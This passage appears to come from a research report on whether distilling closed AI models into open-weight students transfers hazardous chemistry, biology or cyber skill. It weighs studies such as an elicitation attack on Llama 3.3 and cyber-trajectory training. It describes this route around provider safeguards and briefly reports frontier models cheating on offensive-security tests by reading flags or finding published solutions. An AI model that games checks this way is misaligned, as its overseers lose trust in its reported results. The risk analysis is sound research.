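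To find out whether the teacher was necessary, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained the same students on two other kinds of text. First, they trained each student on questions and answers it had generated itself, so any gain would have come from the training procedure rather than from Claude. Second, they trained the students on 14 million tokens of open chemistry textbooks, which stood in for public information. Both had small or negative effects, as measured by anchored comparison. The team also rewrote the textbooks as questions and answers, in case the format explained the failure, and again found no significant gain.

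| What Llama 3.3 70B received | Average gap recovered, % |
|---|---|
| Training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8 |
| Training on answers from Claude 4 Opus | 71.1 |
| Training on textbooks | −4.6 |
| Training on textbooks rewritten as questions and answers | −1.7 |
| Twenty of the teacher's answers in the prompt, no training | 17.5 |

All the percentages in the table use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model, even when the teacher was the newer Claude 4 Opus. The 71.1% therefore means that the student closed 71.1% of the gap between its untrained performance and that of the older model, which it surpassed on one task. It does not mean that the student acquired 71.1% of Opus's capability. If Opus were one and a half times as far above the untrained student as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, the same student would have recovered about 47% of the gap to Opus.

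Each successive teacher from Anthropic and OpenAI produced a better student, even though the open model being trained stayed the same. As with the paired models, a risk estimate made when Llama 3.3 came out would soon have been too low.

Performance also improved with more data, up to 10,000 examples on some tasks but only up to about 500 on others. Some of this improvement may reflect longer answers, because the researchers ran the experiment before they introduced their length controls and could not afford to repeat it.

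The subject of the training data mattered more. The researchers generated new sets of benign questions, some more closely related to the target tasks than others, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on each set. Questions that called for the same kind of work as the target tasks, in the same branch of chemistry, recovered 33.7% of the gap. Other questions from that branch recovered 28.6%, biology questions recovered 16.9%, and questions from a different branch of chemistry recovered 11.2%. Training on hazardous chemistry, which safeguards are meant to block, recovered 50.9%.

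This pattern helps rule out the explanation that the student gained only by copying Claude's style. The answers in every subject came from Claude and had a similar length and layout, so the subject should have made little difference if style were the only cause. The pattern also means that, to remove most of the gain, a provider would have to restrict a fairly specific area of benign chemistry, but not science as a whole.

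### Whether the comparison isolates the closed model

The two baselines show that the student needed a better source than itself or a textbook, but not that the source had to be a closed model. The textbooks covered school and undergraduate chemistry, whereas a determined person could also use specialist journals, patents and a search engine. Textbooks also explain principles more often than they set out complete procedures, so they differ from Claude's answers in content as well as quality. A fairer test of public information would be to train the student on published procedures like those the researchers used to validate their judge.

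A more serious gap is that Kaunismaa and colleagues compared only teachers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the results do not show how much of the 38.8% depended on a closed teacher. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download from January 2025, scored 3.9 on the benign research-level questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.6. Someone might therefore have obtained similar or better training data from an open model, without a provider monitoring them or closing their account, or might have used that model directly.

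The objection is strongest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and weaker for the best closed model at any given time, because distilling a closed model adds risk only to the extent that its answers are better than those of the strongest open model available. The rise to 71.1% with Claude 4 Opus suggests that a better teacher helps, but that experiment also had no open-weight teacher for comparison, which is the most important control missing from the study for assessing marginal risk.

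### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

The researchers call their method an elicitation attack, a name that suggests training brings out ability the student already has rather than teaching it new facts. If that is mainly what happens, the developer of an open model could limit the gain by keeping hazardous material out of the original training data. That precaution would achieve less if the harmless answers supply facts the student lacks.

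Kaunismaa and colleagues tested directly whether training had taught Llama 3.3 70B new facts. For four tasks, they took 40 answers from the model before training and 40 after, and counted how often it named a valid sequence of reactions for the target substance. The rate stayed at 100% on one task, rose from 16% to 17% on another and from 0% to 11% on a third, and fell from 23% to 0% on the fourth.

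The paper describes the rise as evidence that entirely benign data can teach a model a hazardous fact it did not know. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. Eleven per cent of 40 answers is about four, and a difference between none and four could easily be chance. The untrained model may also have known the sequence but named it too rarely for it to appear in 40 attempts. The loss on the fourth task, from about nine answers to none, is statistically much clearer than the gain. Training seems to have changed which facts the model produced without clearly adding to them.

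Three other results are consistent with the training having improved the model's use of knowledge it already had. When the researchers put the correct sequence of reactions in the prompt, the trained model generally used it at least as well as the untrained one, and much better on two tasks. The trained model also tended to improve least on tasks that required it to work out how to make a substance, where missing facts should hurt most. It improved on the benign research-level tasks as well, which suggests a general gain in chemistry.

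Part of the gain may have come simply from showing the model how thorough a good answer should be. Putting three of the teacher's answers in the untrained Llama's prompt before each task recovered 15.4% of the gap, and using 50 recovered no more. Training on thousands of answers recovered more than twice as much, so it must have added something that examples in the prompt could not. The comparison is rough, because the team selected and generated the prompt examples differently and did not filter them by length.

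The student most likely learned what a complete answer looks like and became better at choosing and connecting technical details, and it may also have picked up a few facts. Textbooks would not teach the first two well even if they contained all the facts, which would explain why they failed as training data.

### From a written score to a working procedure

Nobody carried out any of the procedures, so the results measure only the quality of the written instructions. On the benign research-level tasks, the trained Llama scored 1.41, compared with nearly 3 for Claude and 4.6 for published procedures. A model can therefore recover a substantial share of the gap, about 31% in this case, and still write poor instructions. These tasks were harder than the weapons tasks, so the scores do not carry over directly.

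Average quality is also a weak guide to whether a procedure works. Anchored comparison averages over subgoals, but someone following the instructions has to succeed at all of them. Suppose a procedure has 20 essential steps and errors occur independently. Raising the chance that each step is right from 70% to 80% raises the chance that the whole procedure is right from less than 0.1% to about 1%. A rise from 90% to 95% per step takes it from about 12% to 36%. The same kind of improvement can therefore be nearly worthless at a low level of skill and very valuable at a higher one, and a PGR does not measure the student's absolute level of skill.

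The result also depends on who reads the instructions. An experienced chemist may spot and correct a wrong detail, while a novice may not know that anything is wrong. The version of the judge's instructions that the experts reviewed described a reader with years of laboratory experience, but the experts had to say which answer would help a novice more. They agreed with the judge most of the time, which suggests that the two standards rank answers similarly, though neither measures how far either reader would get.

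Undetected mistakes could bias the result in the student's favour. An untrained model tends to be vague where a model trained on Claude's detailed answers may give specific but wrong information. To account for this, the researchers instructed the judge to penalise a wrong detail more heavily than a missing one, but the judge can only penalise mistakes it detects.

The error margins understate the uncertainty. The researchers calculated them from the variation among repeated answers to the same tasks, so they don't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Because there were only eight tasks and performance varied widely between them, a different set of eight could have produced a noticeably different average, even with the same models and training data.

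Some features of the design make the estimate too low. Kaunismaa and colleagues used only harmless data and did not try to find the best possible training set. They also used no reinforcement learning, which they expect would improve the result. The figures are therefore closer to what a competent first attempt would achieve than to a worst case.

The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and the recovered share could rise or fall with newer ones. Current closed models would provide better answers than Claude 4 Opus did. Current open-weight models know more chemistry than Llama 3.3 70B, so they need less help with these tasks, but they may learn more from a good teacher. Even if the share fell, a newer student could be more dangerous than the Llama in the experiment because it would start from a higher level. Any repeat of the study should therefore report the absolute scores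 of both student and teacher alongside the PGR.

### Extending the result to biology and cyber operations

Kaunismaa and colleagues listed biology as an open question in their conference slides, describing it as more dependent on knowledge than chemistry is. If training mainly improves how a student model uses the knowledge it already has, it should help less on tasks that require specialised facts the model lacks.

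One of the eight tasks in the chemistry study turned out to concern mainly a biological agent, and the student trained on benign biology answers did unusually well on it. This result is consistent with the effect extending to biology, but it comes from only one task and one student. It also means that the 16.9% recovered with biology data overstates how well training on biology transfers to chemistry.

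A proper test in biology would also have the problem of grading text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites two written results, neither of which involved distillation. A frontier model answered 43.8% of troubleshooting questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for experts, and novices with AI assistance improved 4.16-fold on computer-based tasks. The paper considers both figures informative but says they should be read with the benchmarks' limits in mind. It also notes that models can solve some benchmarks based on genetic sequences by using simple statistics, such as sequence length, so a high score need not reflect biological skill. A PGR calculated from such a benchmark would have the same weakness.

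A convincing biological version of the experiment would need new questions, a comparison between the closed teacher model and the best open-weight one, and a search engine for the untrained student model. Experts would check the answers for errors that would stop a procedure from working. People would then need to attempt safe laboratory tasks with help from either the trained or the untrained student model, since only their results would show whether better text leads to better laboratory work.

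Cyber operations avoid part of the grading problem because evaluators can check whether a program runs and whether a simulated attack reaches its target. But the student models in the chemistry experiment only had to write a single long answer, so their results are weak evidence about tasks that require a long chain of actions.

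## How much teacher data a small open model needs

Kaunismaa and colleagues trained their student models on 5,000 answers, and on some tasks extra data stopped helping after about 500. The amount matters because a person has to collect the data before the closed model's developer intervenes, and a thousand requests attract far less attention than a million. Researchers have studied how much data is needed most closely in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check.

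### From a thousand traces to 800,000

The best-known small-data results date from early 2025. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Gemini's API returned the model's reasoning at the time. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

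They tested the student on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 problems for strong high-school students. The student solved 8 before training and 15 after, while Gemini solved 18, so training closed 70% of the gap. When they also made the trained model keep reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped early, it solved 17.

The controls varied the data and kept the teacher and the student the same. The student solved only 11 problems after training on a random thousand of Gemini's traces. It solved 16 after training on all 59,000 traces the team had collected, which took more than 50 times as much computing as training on 1,000. The comparison is rough because the test had only 30 problems, and the 95% interval for the full set's advantage over the selected 1,000 runs from −13 to +20 percentage points. The team collected 59,000 traces to end up with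 1,000, so the number of requests to the teacher can be much larger than the number of training examples.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same student on 817 problems. They chose the problems from a pool of tens of millions with the help of several models, and took solutions from human experts, DeepSeek-R1 and smaller open models. The student's AIME score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The two teams measured different starting scores for the student because Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem and Muennighoff and colleagues took one. Gains within each study are therefore more informative than differences between the studies.

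Ye and colleagues compared their set with two much larger ones. Training on 114,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 gave an AIME score of 50.2%. Training on 100,000 problems with ordinary worked solutions gave 6.5%, well below the model's score before training. Averaged over ten tests, the model trained on their set scored 14.5 points higher than the one trained on the DeepSeek-R1 examples and 40.5 points higher than the one trained on the worked solutions. The paper's headline figure is the 40.5-point advantage.

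In contrast, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used a large dataset in *DeepSeek-R1*, fine-tuning six open-weight models on 800,000 examples generated with its own reasoning model. As a control, the company gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. The distilled model of the same size scored much higher on AIME (72.6% compared with 47.0%) and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (57.2% compared with 40.2%). DeepSeek did not report the students' scores before training.

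The table compares the 32-billion-parameter students. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of PhD-level biology, chemistry and physics.

| Study | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024, % | GPQA Diamond, % | Control, AIME 2024, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 26.7 → 50.0 | 49.0 → 56.6 | 59,000 traces from the same teacher: 53.3 |
| Ye and colleagues | Human experts and open models | 817 | 16.5 → 57.1 | 48.0 → 66.7 | 114,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1: 50.2 |
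| DeepSeek-AI | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | Not reported → 72.6 | Not reported → 62.1 | Reinforcement learning without a teacher: 47.0 |

DeepSeek's student scored 22.6 points more on AIME than the s1 student, but it also had a better teacher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% and Gemini 60.0%, so the students reached 91% and 83% of their teachers' scores. Muennighoff and colleagues also list two other 32-billion-parameter models, each trained on 17,000 examples, which help separate the effect of the teacher from that of the amount of data. The one trained on data from DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.3%, and the one trained on data from QwQ-32B-Preview, a weaker open model, scored 43.3%. DeepSeek's student was trained on 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 examples and scored only 9 points more than the model trained on 17,000. The question sets differed, so these comparisons aren't controlled, but they suggest that the teacher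 mattered more than the amount of data once a student had several thousand examples.

Newer work also finds that the amount alone is a poor guide. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that 100,000 traces from the developers' own trillion-parameter model produced better students than 800,000 from DeepSeek-R1. The students were a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and the training set-up was the same for both teachers. The developers attribute the result to their model's clearly separated reasoning steps. Because they changed both the teacher and the amount, the result does not show how many DeepSeek-R1 traces would have been enough.

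Traces also vary greatly in length. *Compress-Distill* (2026) describes 48 training runs with two teachers and four students, in which other models shortened the traces before training. This cut the training text to 12–30% of its original length and made training 2.0 to 7.6 times faster, but reduced accuracy somewhat. Training on answers without any reasoning was unstable, and some of the smaller students kept generating text without stopping.

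Of the three early studies, only s1 used a closed teacher. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the s1 team later replaced Gemini's traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1 and reported a better student. In mathematics, therefore, the open-weight teacher was at least as useful as the closed one. The chemistry study lacked such a comparison. The s1 comparison covers only two teachers from early 2025, and a closed model well ahead of every open one could still supply something that open models cannot.

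### Drawing out an ability or teaching it

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a thousand examples can improve a model that has already read trillions of words because its original training, or pre-training, included a great deal of reasoning. On this account, the student could already reason at length, and the traces just activated this ability. Ye and colleagues propose a similar explanation, the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis, which requires that the model already have the relevant knowledge and that the examples show it how to use that knowledge in a long chain of steps. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the s1 result again and concludes that the ability is latent in the pre-trained weights, but it does not add a new test of that claim.

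Alternatively, the traces may teach the student something it could not do before, such as a way of checking its work or a method for a class of problems. Either explanation could account for a higher score, so an experiment has to vary what the student knew beforehand or remove the teacher to tell them apart.

Ye and colleagues also trained an older student model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It had the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5 but was pre-trained on less mathematical text, and of lower quality. The older model scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for Qwen2.5, and about 60% on an easier set of 500 competition problems, compared with 94.8%. The examples were evidently not enough to make up for the weaker pre-training.

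This is the most direct evidence for the first reading, but the team did not report the older model's score before training, so the size of its gain is unknown. Both models had also gone through further training after pre-training, which may have differed between them.

DeepSeek trained its large base model without a teacher. It used only reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and a fixed format, and showed the model no examples of reasoning. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Since rewards only strengthen what a model already does some of the time, the base model must already have had much of the ability. However, recent pre-training data may contain reasoning traces copied from other models, which would mean a teacher was involved after all. To address this, DeepSeek repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's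 o1, the first reasoning model. It scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

The control in the distillation experiment suggests the opposite. The 32-billion-parameter model reached only 47.0% with reinforcement learning, roughly the level the s1 student reached with 1,000 traces, but 72.6% with 800,000 traces. The student may have learned methods from the large dataset that it would not have found by itself. Longer or better reinforcement learning might also have produced those methods, so the difference does not prove that they were new to the model.

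A more decisive test would let the untrained student attempt each problem hundreds of times. If training mostly helped on problems the student had already solved once or twice, it made existing ability more reliable. Success on problems the student had never solved would suggest that it had learned something new. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the untrained model up to 64 attempts per question, and it still fell short of the trained model. But they scored only its most common answer, so a correct answer that appeared once among many attempts would not count.

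On balance, the evidence suggests that training on about a thousand examples draws out ability the open model already has. It is unclear how much of the gain is new learning when the dataset is hundreds of times larger. The difference affects which defences can work. If a few traces are enough to draw out existing ability, limits on the number of requests will achieve little, and the traces need not come from a closed model. If the student has to learn the skill from the teacher, it will probably need more data from a teacher that has mastered it, which gives the closed model's developer more opportunity to intervene.

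### Small students and strong teachers

The DeepSeek students show how much performance depends on model size. They all learned from the same 800,000 examples, so the quantity of data cannot explain the differences in their scores. The table gives the percentage scores of the Qwen students and their teacher.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
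| 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Teacher (DeepSeek-R1) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

On MATH-500, the easier set of competition problems, the smallest student achieved most of its teacher's score. On GPQA Diamond, it scored slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, and on the programming test it achieved about a quarter of its teacher's score.

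A very strong teacher can be the wrong choice for a small student. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small students could do worse when trained on long traces, or on traces from a large teacher, than when trained on simpler material. The disadvantage was smaller for students specialised in mathematics, which suggests that the others lacked some of the knowledge needed to follow the reasoning.

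Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this relationship systematically. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted a formula for the student's loss:

L_S = L_T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss on ordinary text, L_T is the teacher's, N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants fitted to the results. More data shrinks only the second term in the brackets. If the terms for size and data are both 0.3, for example, unlimited data would halve their sum, and the student's size would determine the rest.

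The factor g describes how hard the teacher is to imitate:

g = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

Here L̃ is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ are further fitted constants. As the teacher improves, L_T falls and g rises. At first the fall in L_T matters more, and the student improves too. Eventually the rise in g outweighs the fall in L_T, and a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the best teacher size can be calculated from the student's size. Busbridge and colleagues later found that the teacher's size matters only through its loss, and that the gap depends on how well the two models learn, which size only partly determines.

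Their formula predicted losses to within about 1%. It also implies that ordinary training matches or beats distillation once the student has enough data and computing power. Distillation is more efficient below that threshold, which rises with the student's size, if the teacher already exists or has other uses. For someone querying a finished closed model, the teacher already exists, and they will usually have far too little data to reach the threshold.

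That application is an inference, because Busbridge and colleagues trained students from scratch on the teacher's full token probabilities. A person using an API fine-tunes an already trained model on text, and cares about a particular skill more than average loss. The formula therefore does not give the number of replies such a person would need. The capacity gap may also be less of an obstacle for larger students, since the newest teachers in the chemistry study showed no sign of being too strong to learn from.

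### Epoch AI's measurements

The benefit of distillation can also be measured by how much pre-training it replaces. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, estimates this for the Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained by distillation. Matching their scores without distillation would have taken several times as much computing power in pre-training for GPQA Diamond, and at least a hundred times as much ("multiple orders of magnitude") for the MATH competition problems.

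Epoch AI finds the difference between the two tests suspicious and doubts that either figure describes general ability. For a broader estimate, it cites Olmo 3, a family of open models that outperformed others of their size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of their training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit. It also notes that people who compared replies preferred GPT-5 to OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model does worse on some tests. It tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the computing power needed for a broad range of skills severalfold, probably less than tenfold, and by much more if a developer cares only about a narrow skill.

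The narrow case is the relevant one for someone seeking a hazardous capability, but the two estimates differ too much to predict the saving on a hazardous task from either. They also come from finished models that differ in several ways, not from a controlled comparison. CNAS describes Epoch AI's measurements as limited and calls for experiments that build on them. *The distillation panic*, from the newsletter Interconnects, adds that modern training often uses a teacher at several stages, which obscures what the teacher contributed. For example, a teacher may create data for a small model that then prepares data for a larger one.

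Some details of the measurements are also uncertain. Epoch AI says the Qwen models learned from DeepSeek-R1's full token probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes supervised fine-tuning on generated examples. The paper is the better authority, and training on generated examples makes the result more relevant to closed models, whose customers can usually collect only text. The newsletter estimates the dataset at about 4 billion tokens, while CNAS attributes an estimate of 6.4 billion to Epoch AI. Either figure is more than 400 times the 9.7 million tokens in the chemistry study.

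### Reasoning habits, rare facts and laboratory skill

Small datasets work unusually well for mathematics. A problem includes almost everything needed to solve it, and a recent open model has already learned the standard theorems, so a student model can improve a great deal just by working more carefully. Many hazardous tasks also depend on practical skill and facts that are hard to find.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's replies and found that the models picked up its style much better than its factual knowledge. The later results in mathematics do not contradict this finding, because the replies contained short answers instead of long reasoning traces and so gave the models little reasoning to copy.

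DeepSeek's own models show a similar difference between reasoning and recall. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model, but only R1 had extensive training in reasoning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 39.2% for V3. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 scored 30.1% and V3 scored 24.9%, and R1 did worse than V3 on a Chinese version. No stronger teacher supplied R1 with facts, so the comparison only shows that better reasoning does little to replace missing knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), which tested 14 models including some of DeepSeek's distilled ones, reached a similar conclusion about letting models reason for longer. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on recall-heavy tasks.

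A large improvement in mathematics does not guarantee any improvement in science. The student trained on 114,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 tripled its AIME score but lost 5 points on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, although its training data included science. Ye and colleagues used only mathematical examples, yet their student gained almost 19 points on GPQA Diamond, presumably because it made better use of science it already knew.

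None of these experiments included a hazardous task, so any conclusions about biology and cyber operations are inferences. Small datasets should transfer general habits more easily than rare facts, because a habit such as checking each step can appear in every trace, while a rare fact may appear once or not at all. A capable open model that already knows the relevant science might therefore need few examples to reason about it better. The closest thing to a direct test is the chemistry study, where longer answers may explain part of the gain from extra data.

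If a hazardous task depends on facts the open model lacks, more teacher data helps only if it contains those facts or lets the model work them out. The teacher's safeguards are designed to withhold those facts. Practical laboratory skill is probably even harder to transfer, because people learn much of it by doing the work and seldom write it down.

Programming is closer to mathematics, because a computer can check the result and the relevant knowledge is widely published. DeepSeek's distilled models did well on competition problems, but each of those problems is solved by one self-contained program. Teaching a model the long chains of actions in a cyber operation could take quite a different number of examples.

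## Experiments on transferring cyber skill from frontier agents

A cyber operation is a long chain of dependent actions, so researchers teach this skill to open-weight models by training them on agent trajectories, which are records of another model's work on a task. Academic and industry researchers have published several such experiments since August 2025, and OpenAI described one of its own in November 2026. Most of the published studies used open-weight teachers, so they are better evidence that trajectories can improve a student model than that the teacher must be closed.

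### What trajectories add to answers

A trajectory shows planning, tool use and often recovery from failed commands, unlike a finished answer. The recoveries are especially useful for long tasks because they show the student model how to respond to its own mistakes.

Cyber tasks also have an advantage that chemistry lacks, which is that a computer can often check success. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a contestant has to find a hidden string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or file. The checker only has to compare two strings. Tests on real software need a stricter rule. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberFactory*, set out the one used by CyberGym, a test in which a model has to reproduce a known flaw in a program:

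success(x) = 1 if input x crashes the unpatched program and does not crash the patched one; otherwise 0

Also running the input on the patched program rules out crashes with an unrelated cause. By contrast, the language model that judged the chemistry answers missed about half of the planted mistakes. Automatic checks also let researchers discard failed trajectories before training, and can provide the reward for any later reinforcement learning.

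A model can still pass such a check without having the skill the check is meant to measure. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 frontier models at 23 offensive security tasks. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts solved the task honestly. Earlier audits found much less cheating (a NIST audit found it in 0.3% of logs from one benchmark), so the rate evidently depends on the set-up and on how closely auditors look. In a distillation experiment, cheating can inflate the student's score, and it can also enter the training data if the teacher cheated and the checker didn't notice.

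### Capture-the-flag puzzles in 2025

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon's AI laboratory, trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 9,464 trajectories. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, wrote the trajectories by simulating both the player's commands and the computer's responses. It used solutions that human contestants had published, so some of the skill in the data came from people.

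The researchers tested the students on 323 puzzles from three collections, pitched at high-school, university and professional level. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 22.0% before training and 33.4% after, or 71 puzzles and then 108. Most of the puzzles it solved, both before and after training, came from the high-school collection:

| Collection | Puzzles | Solved before training | Solved after training |
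|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (high school) | 91 | 60 | 75 |
| NYU CTF Bench (university) | 192 | 9 | 26 |
| Cybench (professional) | 40 | 2 | 7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37.2% of the same puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best closed model in the comparison, solved 43.3%. Training closed 75% of the gap to the older Claude model and 54% of the gap to the newer one. The smallest student improved from 13.3% to 23.2%, slightly above the untrained 32-billion-parameter model. Zhuo and colleagues' best model solved about 12 fewer puzzles than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their description of it as matching that model is generous.

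The same team published a follow-up that month, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They had two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt puzzles in working environments, then trained students on 486 trajectories in which the model captured a real flag. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.9% of the test puzzles, a gain of 9.9 points. That is about five puzzles fewer than the *Cyber-Zero* student solved after training on nearly 20 times as many trajectories.

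There are two plausible explanations for such a small loss. Each trajectory from a real environment may be more useful for training, because the computer's responses in it are correct. Or much of the gain in both studies may have come from skills that are quick to learn, such as using the tools and continuing after an error, so thousands more examples would add little. The two studies used different teachers and puzzles as well as different amounts of data, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

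Training on too little data can lower a model's score. When Zhuo and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter student on a tenth of the puzzles in the *Cyber-Zero* set, its score on the high-school collection fell slightly, from 60.4% to 58.2%. Training on the full set raised it to 73.6%.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The *Cyber-Zero* student solved 7 of the 40 Cybench puzzles. According to Kouremetis, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them in 2026 and called the test saturated, though Anthropic had not audited the results for cheating. OpenAI has also trained its gpt-oss model on capture-the-flag puzzles, but it did so to estimate the worst case before releasing the model, not to study distillation.

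### Real software in 2026

Two studies from August 2026 used flaws in real programs instead of puzzles. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) is the more informative one about distilling closed models, because one of its teacher models was closed. The researchers, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two universities, collected 1,194 successful trajectories from GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, as it worked on flaws planted in open-source software. They used these trajectories to train three versions of Google's open-weight Gemma 4. In the main test, SEC-bench, models try to repair 150 known vulnerabilities.

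The study also included the control that the chemistry experiment lacked. Gemma 4 31B, the largest student, served as a second teacher and produced 880 successful trajectories. Training Gemma on its own successes adds no knowledge from a stronger model. Comparing that result with the result of training it on the closed teacher's trajectories therefore gives an estimate of what the closed teacher contributed.

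| Student | Repairs before training, % | After learning from Gemma 4 31B, % | After learning from GPT-5.4-mini, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.0 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini scored 74.0%, so the largest student closed about 92% of the gap to its closed teacher. The student would have closed 42% of the gap by learning from its own trajectories, so at most 8.0 of the 14.7 points it gained came from using the closed teacher. Some of those 8.0 points may be due to the number of trajectories, because the closed teacher supplied more of them. In a separate test with the 12-billion-parameter student and Gemma as the teacher, training on 220 trajectories left the student worse than before, and its score was still rising at 880.

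On this test, the closed teacher made no clear difference for the two smaller students, whose results differ by one or two repairs out of 150. The largest student scored 8 points higher with the closed teacher, but that is only 12 repairs, so chance could explain part of the difference. On a second test of 230 vulnerabilities in other programming languages, students of all three sizes scored higher with the closed teacher, by 2.4 to 6.7 points. The closed teacher's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

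Lbath and colleagues also examined what the students had learned to do. They split each model's score into two parts:

score = c × q_v + (1 − c) × q_u

Here c is the share of tasks on which the model tested its repair after making it, q_v is its success rate on those tasks, and q_u is its success rate on the rest. Before training, the 12-billion-parameter model tested its repairs on only 20.7% of tasks. After training, it tested them on 82.7%, while q_v hardly changed. The 31-billion-parameter model already tested its repairs on 92.7% of tasks before training, and its q_v rose by 10.1 points. Training on the trajectories therefore seems to have taught the weaker student to test its repairs and the stronger one to make better repairs.

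The students also picked up smaller habits. GPT-5.4-mini wrote and tested code in a single command in 51% of its turns, while the students did so in 7–11% before training. Learning from GPT-5.4-mini raised this to 55% for the 12-billion-parameter student and 22% for the largest, but learning from Gemma did not have this effect. OpenAI normally hides its models' reasoning from customers, so the students presumably learned these habits from the visible text, the commands and their results.

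A student's size limited how much it could learn. Of the tasks that GPT-5.4-mini could solve and the student could not solve before training, the largest student learned to solve 62%, the middle one 18% and the smallest 14%. The smallest could also no longer solve any of the nine tasks it had solved before training.

Yang and colleagues worked at a much larger scale and without a closed model. They created OpenAegis by training a 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 on trajectories from GLM 5.2, another open-weight model. OpenAegis reproduced 58.1% of the flaws in CyberGym within an hour each, compared with 29.6% before training and 43.3% for GLM 5.2. The researchers had given GLM 5.2 a written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities, so the trajectories again contained some human expertise. They did not test any closed frontier models, so it is unknown how OpenAegis compares with them.

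| Study | Student | Main teacher | Test | Score before and after, % | Closed model on the same test, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3, 32 billion | DeepSeek-V3 (open) | 323 puzzles | 22.0 → 33.4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 43.3 |
| CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3, 32 billion | DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder (open) | The same puzzles | 22.0 → 31.9 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 43.3 |
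| *CyberForge*, Lbath and colleagues | Gemma 4, 31 billion | GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | 150 repairs | 58.0 → 72.7 | GPT-5.4-mini: 74.0 |
| *CyberFactory*, Yang and colleagues | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion | GLM 5.2 (open) | Reproducing known flaws | 29.6 → 58.1 | None tested |

Scores on agent tasks also depend on the software around the model. OpenAegis scored between 45.6% and 58.1% depending only on how that software handled sessions too long for the model's memory. This 12.5-point difference is larger than the gain from training in either 2025 study, so comparisons are reliable only when every model runs in the same set-up.

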